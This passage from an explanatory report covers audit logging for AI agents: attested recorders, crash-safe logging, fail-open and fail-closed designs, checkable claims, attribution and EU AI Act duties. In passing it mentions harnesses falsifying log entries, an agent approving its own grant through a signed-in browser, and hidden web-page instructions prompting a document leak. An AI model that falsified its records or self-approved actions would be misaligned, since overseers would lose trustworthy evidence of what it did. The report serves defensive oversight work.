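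The ledger's reliability also depends on preventing the harness from writing to it. In the earlier runs, the harnesses had credentials that would have let them add false rows, although none of the five did. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave the harness separate credentials and confined its network traffic to the proxy. All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the results may not apply to agents that work for days, use a browser or send email.

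### Running the recorder in attested hardware

Special hardware can reduce the need to trust the company. Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program and its memory even from the operating system and the machine's administrator. As the software loads, the processor calculates a fingerprint of it, then signs a report containing the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider can then check remotely which software started, a process called remote attestation.

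*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an ordinary signed log to an aircraft crew's logbook, and attested hardware to a sealed flight recorder. The crew could not have built or altered the recorder, so investigators don't have to rely on the crew's honesty.

To rely on a report, the customer has to know the correct fingerprint for the recorder and trust the manufacturer. The report also has to be recent, or the company could reuse one from before it changed the software. To prevent this, the verifier usually sends a random number that the new report must include. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a flaw in how software for verifying attestation reports performs this check, so that software needs testing too.

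Attestation does not prove that the software is correct or that nobody has taken control of it since it started. If SWE-agent ran in attested hardware, its logs would still lack the calls it refused, even though the attestation would correctly confirm that unmodified SWE-agent had written the logs. A recorder in attested hardware is more useful if it is separate from the harness and can observe the agent's actions directly.

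Several working systems use attestation with agents. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a system that lets users verify that a particular safety check ran on an agent's answers. The system detected a changed line in the check and an altered answer, and it slowed the checks and answer generation by 25% to 38%. But it attests to the safety check, not to a log of the agent's actions.

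*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, which uses AMD and NVIDIA hardware to run many agents in one protected virtual machine. Omega logs model calls, tool calls and policy decisions, and returns the relevant part of the log with each result. Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, but Omega can reuse many of the attestation reports. Attesting each task's input and output took about 0.2 seconds more. The paper does not measure the overhead of logging separately. The prototype also lacks the hardware barrier that would separate agents from the logging software, so the paper does not show that the log would survive a compromised agent.

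### Airlock

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the recorder is more clearly separate. The agent and its harness run in one protected virtual machine and the recorder runs in another. The agent's machine has no disk or network connection of its own, so its file and network requests must go through the recorder's machine, which checks them against a policy and logs them. Even an agent that took full control of its own machine could not edit the log.

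Airlock batches its records, every two seconds by default, and anchors them with Azure Confidential Ledger, an append-only service run by Microsoft. It opens a new HTTPS connection only after the service has stored a record of that connection. If an intruder later takes over the recorder, the anchored records remain intact, and the intruder could remove only the last few seconds of other activity, such as file accesses. However, the intruder could falsify everything recorded from then on. Airlock also adds a record every ten seconds when nothing is happening, so a reader can tell an idle agent from a recorder that someone has switched off.

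Abdollahi and colleagues measured the delay on 12 tasks, running each six times. Waiting for the anchoring service added an average of 259 milliseconds per new HTTPS connection, or 3.8 seconds per task. The average task took 95.0 seconds with the complete system, 4% longer than with Airlock running without its log (91.4 seconds) and about 11% longer than without Airlock (85.7 seconds).

These figures are approximate because no commercial processor with the required Arm technology was available. The researchers used an emulator to check that the system worked, and measured its speed on a development board that imitates the missing features. They also exclude physical attacks, which is a serious limitation for the customer in the build.py case if the company keeps the machine in its own office.

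Unlike Dai and colleagues' ledger, Airlock would record that something on the agent's machine had both read customers.csv and connected to the outside server. It would not record the uploaded data or the command `python build.py`, because it logs requests that leave the agent's machine, not the programs that run inside it. An investigator would need the harness's log or a record of processes to connect the upload to the command. If the policy allowed connections to that server, Airlock would record the upload as permitted, even if the developer had not wanted it.

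## What happens to the record when the logging system fails?

Even without tampering, a logging system can lose records, because it depends on a disk, a database and a network, any of which can fail while an agent is working. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to refund $450. The gateway allows the refund and the agent issues it. A moment later, the database that holds the gateway's record crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. After the restart, the refund has no entry, but the hash chain still verifies because only its end is missing.

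An outside checkpoint might not reveal the loss, because up to several hundred of the newest entries in Shaw's exports from Oathpost had no checkpoint yet.

### Recording before or after the answer

The refund lost its entry because the gateway answered before the entry was safely on disk. It could have done these steps in either order:

```
     record first                   answer first
1    decide to allow the refund     decide to allow the refund
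2    store the entry on disk        tell the agent
3    tell the agent                 agent issues the refund
4    agent issues the refund        store the entry on disk
```

If the gateway answers the agent before recording the refund, a crash just after step 3 leaves a refund with no entry. If it records first, a crash just after step 2 leaves an entry for a refund that never happened. No design avoids both errors, because the gateway cannot store an entry and answer the agent in a single operation over a network that may fail. Recording first is better for an auditor, who can check a doubtful entry against the payment records but has no reason to look for a refund that isn't in the log.

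Recording first works only if the entry has reached the disk. Programs usually hand their data to the operating system or a database, which may report success while the data is still in memory. PostgreSQL, the database Oathpost uses, waits for the disk by default, but an administrator can turn this off to gain speed. EDB's *synchronous_commit*, a reference page from a company that sells PostgreSQL software, explains that a crash can then lose some recent "allegedly committed" transactions. PostgreSQL's own documentation confirms the risk but adds that the remaining data is not corrupted. The restarted database therefore looks healthy. Even the safe setting works only if the operating system and the disk have stored the data when they report that they have.

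### Thirteen kinds of fault

Shaw tested whether Oathpost's decision service keeps a complete record when something it depends on fails. The service adds each decision to a hash chain in PostgreSQL and waits for the entry to be written to disk before it answers. If it cannot store the entry, it returns an error instead of a decision.

Shaw tested 14 conditions, 13 with a fault and one without, and ran each five times. In each of the 70 runs, a client sent about 30 requests a second for 75 seconds, and most faults lasted 20 seconds. Afterwards, a separate program compared every answer the client received with the chain. Of the 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, and the program found exactly one entry for each of those. It also found no entry without a request and no broken chain.

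The table shows six of the faults, each with 11,139 requests. "Late" means the decision arrived more than two seconds after the request, by which time Oathpost's client library would have stopped waiting.

| Fault | Received a decision | Refused | No answer | No answer, but recorded | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database killed | 8,335 | 2,804 | 0 | 0 | 221 |
| Network to the database cut, then restored | 8,517 | 2,573 | 49 | 45 | 177 |
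| Database slowed by 50 ms each way | 8,609 | 2,321 | 209 | 149 | 316 |
| Evidence storage full | 9,303 | 1,836 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision service killed three times | 9,555 | 352 | 1,232 | 4 | 833 |
| Store of call counters killed | 9,494 | 1,645 | 0 | 0 | 1,092 |

A checker that reports no missing entries might be unable to detect them. To rule this out, Shaw crashed the database in five more runs with delayed disk writes. The checker found seven decisions that clients had received but that were missing from the chain, at least one in each run, although every chain still passed verification.

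This is good evidence that recording first protects the record if the database or the decision service crashes. But the study covers one product on one laptop, and Shaw built both the product and the checker. It also assumes that the operator is honest and that every action goes through the decision service.

The faults stopped programs but never cut the power, and a power cut is a harder test of whether data has reached the disk. Arslan (2026) warns in *Janus* that the virtual disk in Docker Desktop, a program for running software in containers, may report a write as complete when it is not. Arslan used Docker Desktop on a Mac, and Shaw's database ran in it on Windows.

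### Entries for actions that never ran

The faults left entries for decisions that the client received late or not at all. Over the 70 runs, 287 requests got no answer although the chain contained a decision, and one was refused but recorded. Another 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of the total, arrived late. If a client had given up on the refund and refused to run it, the chain could still contain an entry allowing it, so an entry is evidence of what the service decided but doesn't prove that the action ran.

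The payment service's records could show whether the refund happened. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested this approach with a system that records an action before sending it and, after a crash, queries the target to check whether the action took effect. In 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the query resolved the uncertainty every time. Without the query, all 100 cases remained uncertain.

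Repeating an action is risky when it is unclear whether the first attempt succeeded. Three simpler versions of Xu's system each carried out the action more than once in 117 of 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request. The full version, which gave each action an identifier that the target could recognize, never did. But Xu built the target for the experiment, and a real payment service may not recognize repeated requests or answer queries about them.

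### The cost of waiting for the disk

Over five repetitions, Oathpost could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer (range 19.4 to 63.9) while answering 99% of them within half a second. An agent that produces 10,000 records a day averages one every nine seconds, so the median rate would support about 500 such agents if their calls were evenly spread.

The limit exists because each customer has one chain, and the service can add only one entry to it at a time. Each addition occupies the chain for about 13 milliseconds, and writing to disk takes only about 2.5 of them. Most of the rest is spent exchanging messages with the database and preparing the entry. With delayed disk writes, the median rate rose only to 59.6 decisions a second, so a company using that setting would risk losing decisions for almost no gain in speed. When the database was distant, with a delay of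 50 milliseconds in each direction, clients received only about one decision a second.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measured a far larger slowdown. Its prototype returns a signed receipt with each decision, including a field that records whether the entry had been synchronized to disk. With four threads on an Apple M4 Pro, the prototype handled 27,193 requests a second without waiting for the disk but only about 242 when it waited for every entry. The disk wait was similar to Shaw's, at roughly 4 milliseconds with one thread, but it mattered more because the prototype did little other work.

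If a write fails, Beshane's prototype stops accepting requests, because continuing would leave a gap in its numbering. The receipt lets a customer see which decisions might disappear in a crash and later challenge the company to produce the matching entry. But the study measured only one simple policy on one machine and did not inject faults under load, so it is better evidence about overhead than about reliability.

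### Holding the action as well as the answer

Janus, Arslan's system, stores the agent's proposal, the verdict and any human approval in a signed hash chain before the action can go ahead. For tools connected through MCP, a proxy holds the call until the record is on disk. Developers can use a library instead, but then the agent's own software runs the action and could do so despite a refusal.

Over 72 hours of testing, Arslan killed the program that writes the log 81,033 times and found no integrity violations. On a separate test setup, the median added delay was 5.4 milliseconds with one action at a time and 65.9 milliseconds with 256 at once. One disk may not be enough to preserve every acknowledged write. In another test, Arslan killed the main copy of the log and switched to a second copy, which had not yet received one of 40 acknowledged writes. As with the refund, the remaining log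 still passed verification.

In an earlier version of Janus, a restart could also attach an approval to the wrong action. Janus kept the proposal only in memory while a person considered it. If the system restarted before the person answered, the approval applied to whatever the agent proposed next, even if the amount had changed. Janus now recovers the original proposal from the log.

### Fail-open or fail-closed?

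When a company's system cannot store a record, it can let the agent continue (fail open) or refuse the action (fail closed). The case for failing closed is strongest for actions that are hard to reverse, such as paying a refund. If the system fails open, an attacker who can crash the logging system can make the agent act without leaving a record. *An Enforcement-Point Profile for Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026), an Internet-Draft on high-risk agent actions, requires that components enforcing decisions fail closed whenever they are uncertain.

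The drawback is that a fault in the logging system can stop all work. When Shaw filled the evidence storage, Oathpost refused every request until space was freed. Xu's system writes its final evidence after the action and won't mark the action as finished without it. When Xu made those writes fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved, and stopping at that point could not undo what the agent had already done.

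PayPal's gateway for language models blocks requests when access control fails (it "fails closed") but lets them through when monitoring fails (it "fails open"). *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) explains that access rules must still apply during an outage, while a monitoring fault should not interrupt the work of more than 12,000 developers.

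Their experience also shows how failing open can go wrong. The gateway first kept its usage records in an in-memory queue, and it silently lost records when the queue was full, the gateway shut down, or a client disconnected early. The company moved the records to the proxy's access log, so a crash now loses at most a few seconds of records. That is probably acceptable for tracking costs, but the lost records could include the only record of a refund.

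Shaw cites another Internet-Draft, *Enforcement Points for Agents* by Liu and Ni (2026), which recommends that hooks that only observe generally fail open. This conflicts less with Schrock's position than it seems to, because Schrock is discussing components that decide whether an action may run. Those components can still block forbidden actions if an observing hook fails. However, a company that must account for every refund cannot let refunds continue while the only hook that records them is down.

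A company can decide separately for each kind of action whether an agent may proceed during an outage. For example, it could let an agent read public documentation but not issue refunds. It should also check the default setting. Unless the company changes it, Oathpost lets calls run when it gets no decision, even for agents under an enforced policy.

### Gap markers

A gap marker is an entry showing that an action ran without a recorded decision. It lets the agent keep working during an outage, and an auditor can still see which actions skipped the usual check. Oathpost's client library writes the marker to a local file, waits for the disk to confirm the write, lets the action run, and sends the marker to the central system later.

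Shaw tested this with 17,810 calls through the library, in runs with no fault and in runs that killed the database, the decision service or the store of call counters. Every call set to fail closed that ran had a recorded approval. Every call set to fail open left a decision, a gap marker or both. For 65 calls, both exist because the service recorded its decision after the library had stopped waiting. An auditor who adds the two kinds of record would count those calls twice.

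Tracekit, a system by Ghosh (2026), lets a company choose how each class of tool behaves when logging fails. According to Shaw, it blocks tools in the closed class while its signing service is unreachable. Tools in the open class keep running, and the service signs a gap record when it returns. Ghosh forcibly stopped the system 30 times in each storage mode and lost no acknowledged calls, but says this test cannot detect losses that occur before a delayed write reaches the disk.

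A gap marker is weaker evidence than a decision because it doesn't show that any policy allowed the action. It also starts on the client's machine, so anyone who controls that machine could delete it before delivery. Shaw did not test a crash of the client. If the local disk is also full, the library cannot store the marker either, and the company again has to choose between stopping the agent and letting it act without a record.

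## When can the records settle a dispute about what an agent did?

Suppose a firm states that "a person approves every external email" its AI agent sends, and a client's document then reaches a newspaper. The client will want to know whether the statement was true, but nobody can check it as it stands because it doesn't specify a version of the firm's approval rules, a period or any records. One auditor might accept a click in a chat window as approval, while another might require a formal permission for each recipient.

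### Making the claim checkable

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses this example to work out what a checkable claim needs. It has to specify four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it, which an auditor must be able to get from named writers
- the decision rule, which states what evidence leads to what verdict

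The definition adapts a rule from professional auditing. Before accepting a job, an auditor checks that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this check, whatever the logs contain, because it doesn't provide suitable criteria.

In Zhao's version, the firm claims that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. The policy relies on an authorization server, which issues permissions called grants to programs. Before the agent sends such an email, a signed-in person must approve a grant that specifies the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. One grant can list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch.

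The auditor needs three records: the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through. The new claim is narrower than the original because it excludes emails without attachments, even though an agent could leak a secret in the text of a message.

There are three possible verdicts:

- The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one covered email violated the policy. If the violation is a missing grant, the log of grants must be complete for the relevant period.
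- The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records include every covered email and that each one complied.
- In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

### The emails of March

Zhao ran no agent for this case and invented the records to teach the method. The auditor starts with only the agent's configuration, which lets it email any address and includes an approval step. The claim is undecidable at this point because a configuration shows what the agent could do but not what it sent.

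For the email labelled tx-19, the three records agree:

```
10:02:11  authorization server  user:alvarez approves grant g-5531
10:02:14  agent's log           send_email, naming grant g-5531
10:02:15  mail gateway          delivers the email
```

The recipient and the attachment's fingerprint also match, so this email complied with P-7. The claim about March is not yet supported, because the auditor still has to match every other delivery.

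The email tx-23 went to press@example.net on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from Alvarez in the chat window but no reference to a grant. The authorization server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant covering the email. These records therefore contradict the claim, whatever the other emails show.

P-7 requires a grant, so a "yes" recorded by the agent's own interface does not count as approval of this email, even if Alvarez did click it. Because the parties fixed the policy in advance, the firm cannot switch to a looser meaning of "approves" after seeing the evidence.

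For tx-31, the agent's log entry contains no reference to a grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other logs. The firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed, so the verdict for this email is undecidable, and the auditor should not report a violation. The auditor should report the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure. The verdict on tx-23 would also become undecidable if the lost hour overlapped the period in which somebody could have approved a grant for that email.

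Finally, the agent's log lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The log is signed and hash-chained and passes every check. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for this email, but the policy covers only emails the agent sent, so the verdict is undecidable until another record identifies the sender. Zhao suggests that the mail gateway record which program sent each email and check for a grant before delivering it.

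### Why the agent's own log cannot support the claim

Zhao proves that this problem affects any log that only the agent and its operators write. Consider two possible histories of the same month:

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent sent | a, b | a, b, c |
| Emails with a valid grant | a, b | a, b |
| Emails in the agent's signed log | a, b | a, b |
| "Every email had a grant" | True | False |

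An auditor who reads only the agent's log sees the same entries in both histories and has to give the same verdict. Only "undecidable" avoids an error in both, because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints do not distinguish the two histories, because the agent signs and anchors the same two entries in both. Dai and colleagues' falsified logs passed verification for a similar reason.

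The mail gateway's log would distinguish the two histories because it would contain c. That log alone wouldn't show whether c had a grant, but a complete log of grants would.

Refuting a claim is therefore much easier than supporting it. One authenticated email and a complete log of grants can refute the claim even if half the other records are missing. To support it, an auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any violation, including one that nobody suspects. The proof shows only what evidence is necessary, and that evidence may not be sufficient. For example, even a perfect mail gateway would miss a document that the agent uploaded to a website.

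The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The agent and its operators may leave actions out of their log but never invent any.
- Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record what passes through them, and the agent's operators cannot alter or forge those records.
- If an independent record shows an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.

The first assumption does not always hold, since Dai and colleagues made a harness invent entries. Without that assumption, the agent's log would support the claim even less, because its entries could be invented. Some contradictions would also be weaker. For tx-23, the mail gateway's record proves that the email was sent, but the evidence that the agent sent it comes partly from the agent's own entry, which could be invented.

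Whether the second assumption holds depends on who is asking. The firm's IT staff run the mail gateway, and its identity team runs the authorization server. This arrangement may satisfy the firm's internal auditor, but a client who distrusts the whole firm would have to treat all three logs as the firm's own. Under the proof, none of them could then support the claim. The client would need an outside record, such as one from a separate company that delivers the firm's email.

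The third can fail if an agent operates a browser where Alvarez is already signed in, because the agent might approve its own grant.

The same method applies to other claims that companies make about their agents:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "Every external action is logged" | A comparison, in both directions, with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
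| "The agent follows policy P" | The policy's text and version, applied to records of actions and approvals | Whether the agent obeyed rules about meaning, such as "disclose no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | A checkpoint held by another party, and a record that the agent does not write | Whether the log is tamper-proof, and any events that no second record covers |

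Zhao has not tested how reliably auditors reach the right verdict with this method, but proposes an experiment in which researchers would plant known violations, delete some of the records and count the auditors' errors.

### Which agent acted, and for whom?

The fourth email was undecidable partly because the agent's account was shared. *Workload Authorization Grant*, an Internet-Draft (Carleton, 2026), explains how agents come to share credentials. A company may create an agent for each team or code repository, but the person who creates one usually has no authority to set up its access to other services, so in practice all the company's agents share one credential.

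Carleton proposes that a platform hosting agents sign a short-lived statement for each agent, with a permanent identifier that the platform never reuses. An administrator would approve the platform once instead of approving each new agent. The draft is exploratory and covers only agents acting on their own behalf. Its section on attribution is mostly a placeholder.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends OAuth to keep an agent's actions distinct from its user's. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited access without sharing a password. Instead of using the person's login, the agent presents a token that can identify the agent in a field called `client_id` and the user in one called `sub`. An email service could then log that the document agent acted for Alvarez.

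Even this record shows only whose authority the agent used. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent needs the right person's authorization for the particular action as well as a credential. For example, an agent with a valid token might send a document because a web page contained hidden instructions. They reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments reliably let people trace each important action to a person, limit it to what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards.

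Attribution becomes harder when agents delegate to one another. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user wants a refund but does not know which of the three agents was at fault.

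The two researchers propose that each party keep its own records and link them with a shared identifier. The records would cover the user's requests and approvals, the actions taken, the authority each agent passed to the next, and any changes in permission. They could show which agent had failed to pass on a price limit, such as the £20,000 limit on the chair order. But if the user had asked only for something "cheap", the parties could still disagree about what the word meant.

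The design stores records separately from the agent, but it doesn't solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators who all collude. It is also an individual proposal that no IETF working group has adopted.

### What the AIMS draft requires

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has more official backing, because an IETF working group adopted it and replaced it in September with its own draft. It describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), the set of functions a company needs to identify its agents and control what they may do. It is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

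The July version requires durable, tamper-evident audit logs of authorization decisions. Each company decides how long to keep them. At a minimum, the logs must record:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it acted for, if any
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and the authorization decision
- the time and an identifier that links related records
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
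- any later reduction or withdrawal of access, and its cause

As Zhao points out, the list includes the action but not the arguments that determine its effect. A record of tx-23 could contain every listed item and still omit press@example.net, so an auditor could not tell whether the email went to a newspaper or to the firm's outside lawyer. The list also omits the action's result and the policy version. The draft leaves the policy and the compliance criteria to each company.

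The draft is stricter about approvals. It states that confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant from the authorization server. The server could, for instance, send a request to Alvarez's phone and record the answer itself. An agent that controlled only Alvarez's browser could not then approve its own request. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing protocol for this does not suit mid-task approvals well, and that more design work may be needed.

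### Tying an approval to exact arguments

Suppose Alvarez approves an email to the firm's outside lawyer and the agent then changes the recipient. If the record contains only "send_email: approved", the approval appears to cover both versions. AIMS partly addresses this with transaction tokens, which a service can issue for its internal steps. Each token is tied to the details of one transaction, so nobody can reuse it for a different one, such as a larger payment.

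*Agenra* (2026) presents a language for writing authorization rules and describes an optional permit for a single tool call. The permit names the operation and its exact arguments, and the system refuses any call that does not match. Each permit works only once, even if the tool fails, so retrying a failed email requires new approval. The paper proves that every protected call the system allows has used a matching permit issued earlier in the same task.

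*LEANGUARD* (2026) also ties the approval to the system's state at the time of approval. If Alvarez approved a refund and the order then changed in a way that affected the decision, the approval would no longer apply. The agent cannot write approval records, so a note that the customer has already agreed has no effect. Binding approvals this way would have prevented the fault in the early version of Janus, where a restart could attach an approval to a different action.

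An auditor also needs evidence of what the agent sent after the approval. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record cryptographically tied to the exact bytes of the request. An auditor with a copy of the request could then check whether it matches the record.

Exact arguments are most useful when they determine what the action will do. For an email, the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint describe most of what matters. The command `python build.py` describes much less of what will happen, so an approval of it would also have to specify the script's contents and the servers it could contact.

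### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues place these problems in a broader framework. They argue that an audit needs five properties, each of which answers a different question:

| Property | Question | Example from the March emails |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The recipient and attachment of each email |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Earlier attempts, refusals and approvals |
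| Policy checkability | Can an auditor decide whether it complied? | The grant for each email |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The sender of the fourth email |
| Evidence integrity | Can a reader trust the record? | Protection against changes to the logs |

They compared 11 earlier approaches, including safety tests, runtime controls and audit frameworks, and found that none covered all five. Lifecycle coverage and evidence integrity were the most neglected. They judged each approach by what its publication specifies or implements, so commercial products may do better.

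The researchers also ran a security scanner on six open-source agent projects and got 617 findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. The researchers consider projects with such flaws unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but the scan did not assess the quality of any logs.

Their own control, Aegis, gives a better idea of what is feasible. It checks each tool call before it runs and stores a signed, hash-chained record with the full arguments. Over 1,000 calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Aegis was weakest at attribution because it recorded the agent that made each call but not the full chain of delegation behind it. In the flight example, it could identify the agent that bought the ticket but not necessarily the one that dropped the request for a cheap fare.

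They also tested a way to recover some attribution without logs. Each agent's text carries a hidden statistical signal, which an auditor with the right key can use to infer which agent wrote each passage, but not which agent sent it. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, it attributed only about 22% to 24% correctly, while the comparison methods reached at most 4%.

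All of this evidence comes from the researchers' own tools, and they have not yet done a complete audit of a single system with all five properties.

### What no log shows

Even a perfect record of a grant cannot show what Alvarez understood. P-7 ties each approval to the attachment's fingerprint, which software can check but a person can't use to recognize the file. If the approval screen displayed only "Send document?", Alvarez could have approved the wrong file without knowing it. A copy of what the screen displayed would help establish what Alvarez saw. The time before the click may also be informative, since two seconds is too short to read a 40-page contract, but a long delay doesn't prove that anybody read it.

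Asking for approval more often may not help. Zhao warns that approving every action separately may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without enough thought. A person might consider one batch of ten documents more carefully than ten separate prompts. An auditor can still check a batch if the grant lists the documents in it.

Some policies also require judgement that no log can replace. An auditor can mechanically check whether an email had a grant, but not whether its text could identify a customer, because that depends on what the reader already knows.

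A violation of P-7 also does not settle who is legally responsible. A court might blame the firm for letting its agent send tx-23 without a grant, or it might give weight to Alvarez's click in the chat window.

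## What must be recorded by law, and how can private data in the log be protected?

The law may determine whether a log still exists when a dispute begins. In the European Union, the AI Act will require logging by AI systems it classes as high-risk. Data protection law limits what those logs may contain and how long companies may keep them.

### The duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26

Under the Act, a system's provider develops it and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. If an employer buys an agent from a software company to sort job applications, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

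The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after release, and help the deployer monitor its operation.

The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that search for a face in a database. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record for other systems.

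Article 12 also doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or outside checkpoints, so a provider could argue that an ordinary log file is enough. A regulator might reply that Article 12 requires a "level of traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose, and that a log anyone can edit does not provide it.

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the same duty for deployers in paragraph 6. Both must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on their internal governance must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

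Six months may be too short for a dispute. If customers.csv appeared for sale seven months after the upload, a company that had met the minimum could already have deleted the log. The phrase "under their control" is also ambiguous when an agent runs on a vendor's servers. If the vendor lets a customer download logs for only 30 days, it is unclear whether the customer controls logs it never downloaded.

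### When is an agent high-risk?

The Act does not define an agent, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that its broad definition of an AI system covers agents. An agent can be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes sorting job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness. It can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. This second route applies only if the product must be assessed by an outside body.

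Tidying a code repository is not an Annex III use, so the Act would probably not require logging the build.py run. This is less certain for general-purpose agents because, under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

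According to the draft, an employer that uses a general office agent to rank job applicants may take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's, because it has changed what the system is for.

Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Dividing the work among several agents may not change it either. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, reads the draft guidelines as treating components that jointly influence a decision as one system, with some room to exclude purely preparatory steps. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

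### The dates have moved

None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Older guides and some drafts still give the original date of 2 August 2026. The regulation's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

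Many existing systems may escape the duties for longer. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A provider that regularly replaces the model behind its agent may find it hard to argue that the design has stayed the same.

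The amendments also treat machinery separately. The Commission must add requirements to the machinery law that reflect those in the AI Act, including its logging requirements, and the additions must apply by 2 August 2028. For several other kinds of product, the Commission can limit the AI Act's logging duties where existing product law gives equal protection.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, has a new power to order a company to retain any data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. That could include an agent's log, even if the company had planned to delete it.

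### Standards, drafts and advice

If a system conforms to a harmonised European technical standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The rest were still in development.

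One of the missing standards covers logging. Its draft, prEN 18229-1, also covers transparency and human oversight. ISO/IEC 24970, an international project on logging, covers the capabilities a logging system needs and how to structure its records. Following an international standard may be good practice, but it does not by itself create the EU's presumption of compliance.

The IETF's drafts are further from law. As Zhao points out, even a "MUST" in an Internet-Draft such as AIMS binds only those who choose to implement the draft. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture for auditing delegation between agents is at an even earlier stage.

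In the United States, the standards agency NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. NIST's cybersecurity centre is examining how identification, authentication and authorization should work for agents, which would help logs record who acted. A separate draft, NIST AI 300-1, covers how to document models and datasets but leaves whole systems to future work, so it would not cover how to document an agent's tools or approval rules.

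Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed advice on auditability, in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an agreement among researchers, companies and government institutes on priorities for AI safety research. They advise developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. They also say that users should be able to inspect what the agent did for them, and that deployers should protect the logs and make them tamper-evident. When several agents work together, the operator of the system coordinating them should keep their records consistent.

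They also conclude that regulators and standards bodies agree on a baseline of automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive audit trails. That overstates EU law, since Article 12 requires automatic recording but does not mention tamper evidence. Their Chinese examples are closer to operational advice. A cybersecurity standards committee tells operators to log system and user activity, and the national computer emergency team recommends a complete log audit mechanism for OpenClaw.

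| Document | Kind | Effect in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Law | Adopted, but not yet applicable |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft European standard | No presumption of compliance yet |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | International standards project | Voluntary |
| AIMS | Internet-Draft | Voluntary, and may change |
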